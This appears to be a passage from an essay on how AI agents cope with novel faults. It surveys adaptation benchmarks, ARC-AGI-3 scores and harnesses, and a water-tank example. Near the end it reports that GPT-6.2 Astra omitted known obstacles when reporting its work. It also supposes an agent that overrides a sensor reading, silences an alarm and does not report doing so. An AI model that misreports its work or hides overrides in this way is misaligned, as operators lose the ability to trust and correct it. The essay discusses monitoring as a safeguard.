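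SAIL-ON measured whether an agent detected a novelty, whether it could characterise the change, and how well it performed afterwards. For the jet, a completed mission scores 1, an aborted one 0.5 and a failed one 0. An agent should therefore abort whenever it estimates its chance of success at below 50%, which is Chow's rule again, with the penalty for aborting set by the scoring. In the scenario Chadwick and colleagues describe, an agent unaware of novelty does much worse than one that follows this rule, because it keeps sending jets into the range of the improved missiles.

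*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluation of an agent that plays Monopoly. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three simple computer players. The evaluators introduced a novelty during one of the games and kept it for the rest of the trial.

| Novelty | Detection accuracy | Agent's win rate | Best competitor's win rate |
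|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| New class, hard | 48% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| New attribute, medium | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| New representation, hard | 32% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent's ability to detect a novelty was largely separate from its ability to cope with it. It missed most of the hard changes of representation and still won about as often as before, so those changes evidently did it little harm. With the medium change of attribute, it won more often than in the ordinary game. But with the hard new classes, its win rate fell to 28.9%, barely above the 25% expected for each of four equal players. The best competitor won 43.2% of those games, although no competitor's detection accuracy was above 24%.

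These agents had many games to adjust to each change. *NovGrid* (2022), a simple grid world for similar experiments, separately measures the drop in performance when a novelty appears, performance after one more episode, and the level the agent finally reaches. Its developers trained a basic learning agent for 500,000 steps and then changed a key. Performance fell sharply, and the agent eventually settled at a lower reward than before. Performance after one episode seems the most relevant measure for a plant, since a system can't make many more attempts once a tank has run dry.

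### Diagnosing faults in computing services

A language model is trained on a very large collection of text. An agent built on one can run a command, read the result and decide what to run next, so it can repeat the adaptation loop without retraining. The model's parameters stay fixed, but readings from the event are added to its input text. This is the clearest exception to the earlier argument's last premise, that an event is over before there are data to learn from.

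Engineers have tried such agents on root cause analysis, the search for the fault that started a failure. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) explains that this task is hard in online services because a single fault can cascade through many connected components, so the part that shows the symptoms may be working properly.

*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tested eleven language models on 754 cases covering 57 types of fault in two services, a demonstration shop and a train-ticket system. The best accuracy at identifying the root cause was 0.78 for the shop and 0.68 for the ticket system. But models often gave the right answer without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it. GPT-5 (2025) did this in 33.1% of the shop cases and 29.4% of the ticket cases.

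A system can diagnose a fault correctly without confirming the cause, because a given symptom usually has the same cause. Relying on this pattern works well for familiar faults but will fail when a new fault produces a familiar symptom. Scoring only the final answers doesn't distinguish this reliance from real diagnosis.

The agents also worked on stored snapshots of each fault. They could ask for readings but could not test a repair, so the benchmark covers diagnosis but not repair. All 57 fault types were created deliberately. No benchmark of this kind seems to have tested agents on fault types kept secret until the test, as SAIL-ON did with its games.

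*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) gave models written incident reports and asked them for the cause and remedy. Many errors occurred when models had little evidence and made up a plausible cause. In one incident, users could not upload files because of a configuration change in a load balancer, a component that distributes requests among servers. The model identified file uploads as the affected function but attributed the failure to a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". An engineer relying on this diagnosis might have spent the outage examining a database that was working normally.

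The automatic scoring rated that answer highly because it shared many words with the correct one. Incident descriptions tend to have the form "A happened because of B", and an answer that gets A right can score well even if B is wrong. In the tank example, such an answer would be "the furnace lost its cooling water because of a pump fault", which sounds like a diagnosis but leaves out the gauge.

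### Unfamiliar games

The broadest test of adaptation by language-model agents so far is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the player gets no instructions. According to *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent that learns such environments by writing programs, players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and later levels combine the rules into harder puzzles. The foundation published 25 of the games and keeps 55 semi-private for its own evaluations and 55 private for a competition.

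The score rewards players who need few actions. If a human baseline takes h actions on a level and the agent takes a, the agent's score for that level is (h/a)², up to a cap. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of a person who needs 10 actions and an agent that needs 100, which earns the agent 1%. Later levels count for more:

game score = Σ l × (h_l/a_l)² / Σ l

Here l is the level number. The numerator sums over the levels the agent completed, and the denominator sums over all levels. In a game of six levels, an agent that completed the first four with twice as many actions as the baseline would score 10 × 0.25/21, or about 12%. If it used the same number of actions as the baseline, it would score about 48%.

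Scores rose quickly during 2026, but they depend on the harness that connects the model to the game. This software passes observations to the model, sends its actions back to the game and determines what the model can remember.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official, March | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official, July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official, July | 30.2% |
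| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, July | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | ARC Prize Standard, September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | ARC Prize Provider Adapter, September | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score for a level was then capped at 1, and the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. *Schema* gives a cap of 1.15, so the scoring has changed, but far too little to explain the rise.

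In the official July harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that keeps the reasoning and summarises older material when the record gets long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for the two harnesses as 7.8% and 38.3%. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI reports a tripling, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

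François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that harnesses with knowledge of the benchmark are not allowed, but general settings available to every user are fair. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness made by hand for a known game and scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, which shows why he excludes such harnesses.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses used in September. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The harness only partly explains the top score, although *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives it the credit. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar memory features in July and reached 38.3%. A company using an agent in a control room would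 presumably leave its memory on, so the higher score is more relevant there. Without a record of why it ruled out an explanation, an agent may have to rule it out again during the event.

In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported a score of 100% for a newer version of Astra. That would be a gain of 0.1 points if the score was achieved with the Provider Adapter, or 37 points if it was achieved with the Standard harness.

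These results bear on Cummings's 2021 claim that machine learning could not supply the reasoning that uncertain situations require. An agent that works out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game, and then wins in about as few moves as a person, is doing at least some of that reasoning.

### What the games leave out

ARC-AGI-3 counts every action equally, so a wasted move lowers the score only a little, and a player learns the rules largely by trying things. In a plant, an experiment can cause an accident. If Apollo 13 had been scored by counting actions, permanently shutting the fuel-cell valves would have counted as only two moves.

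The games are also turn-based, and an agent could spend an hour computing each move without losing a point. The tank would run out of water in less than an hour, even at half the outflow. The scores don't measure how fast Astra could have played.

In these games, the grid on the screen is always correct. The agent has to find out what the symbols mean, but it never has to detect a faulty sensor whose reading looks normal. SAIL-ON was closer to a real plant in this respect because its levels included sensors that fail or send false data.

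People designed every game, and ARC Prize, which tested the games on people, reports that humans can solve all of them. An agent can therefore rely on each game having consistent rules and a way to win. But if the inlet pipe has torn a hole in the tank wall, there may be no way to keep the furnace cool, and an agent that keeps searching for one loses time that the furnace crew could have used to shut down. The semi-private games prevent an agent's developers from preparing for particular puzzles, but the developers have known the format since March 2026 and can train on as many similar games as they like.

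### Principles or patterns

An agent with broad knowledge might handle a new event by reasoning from principles. Language models learn from text full of physics, pump manuals and accident reports, and conservation of water still holds when two faults occur together. Astra's play is consistent with this kind of reasoning. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. Claude Opus 5 had earlier translated puzzles into algebra and formulated equations for reflections.

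Alternatively, the agent may recognise a pattern it has met before and write reasoning to match. Evidence for this comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on data from the same genre, though his tests can't identify what data Anthropic used.

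Both accounts predict success when the rules and their combination are familiar. Their predictions differ when familiar rules combine in an unfamiliar way, as in the pump trip with the frozen gauge. The evidence against Opus 5 in such cases comes from one game and one model, and Astra's near-perfect score on games it had not seen is evidence for the opposite view. A reasonable conclusion is that the best agents of late 2026 can reason through some new combinations, and that nobody knows how often they can do so outside games.

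Recognition and reasoning can also work together. The firefighters in Klein's studies mostly recognised what to do, and an engineer who applies a water balance has first recognised that the problem calls for one. A plant's designers need to know how often the agent succeeds on combinations of faults it has never encountered, in a simulator of their own plant, with the faults chosen by people who have not spoken to the agent's developers.

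### A confident wrong repair

An agent that improvises can do more damage than a classifier that assigns the wrong label, because the agent acts on its mistake. Suppose the tank's agent receives readings of no inflow, normal outflow and a steady level. Either the inflow meter has failed and water is still arriving, or the pump has tripped and the level gauge has frozen. A single broken meter is more common than the other two faults together, say 19 times as common, so the agent is right to assign it a 95% probability.

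If the agent acts on that explanation, it leaves the outflow unchanged and replaces the inflow reading with a calculated value of 2 cubic metres a minute. This brings the residual in the water balance to zero and stops the alarm, removing the only sign that something was wrong. The tank is dry a quarter of an hour after the pump tripped.

The agent's 95% estimate was accurate, so better calibration would not have helped. The agent should have compared the expected losses. If an empty tank is a loss of 1,000 and halving the outflow for a few minutes is a loss of 10, leaving the outflow alone has an expected loss of 50, because the worrying explanation has a 5% chance of being true. Halving the outflow loses a fifth as much and gives someone time to go up and check the tank with a measuring rod.

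An operator who supervises such an agent also depends on its account of what it did. In OpenAI's tests, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. With the tank, the agent might not report that it had overridden the inflow reading. It is safer to have a separate program log every override and display the original readings next to the agent's corrected ones.

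Designers can also restrict an agent's actions. For example, they can let it reduce flows but not increase them, or place it under run-time assurance, with a monitor that does not depend on the frozen gauge.
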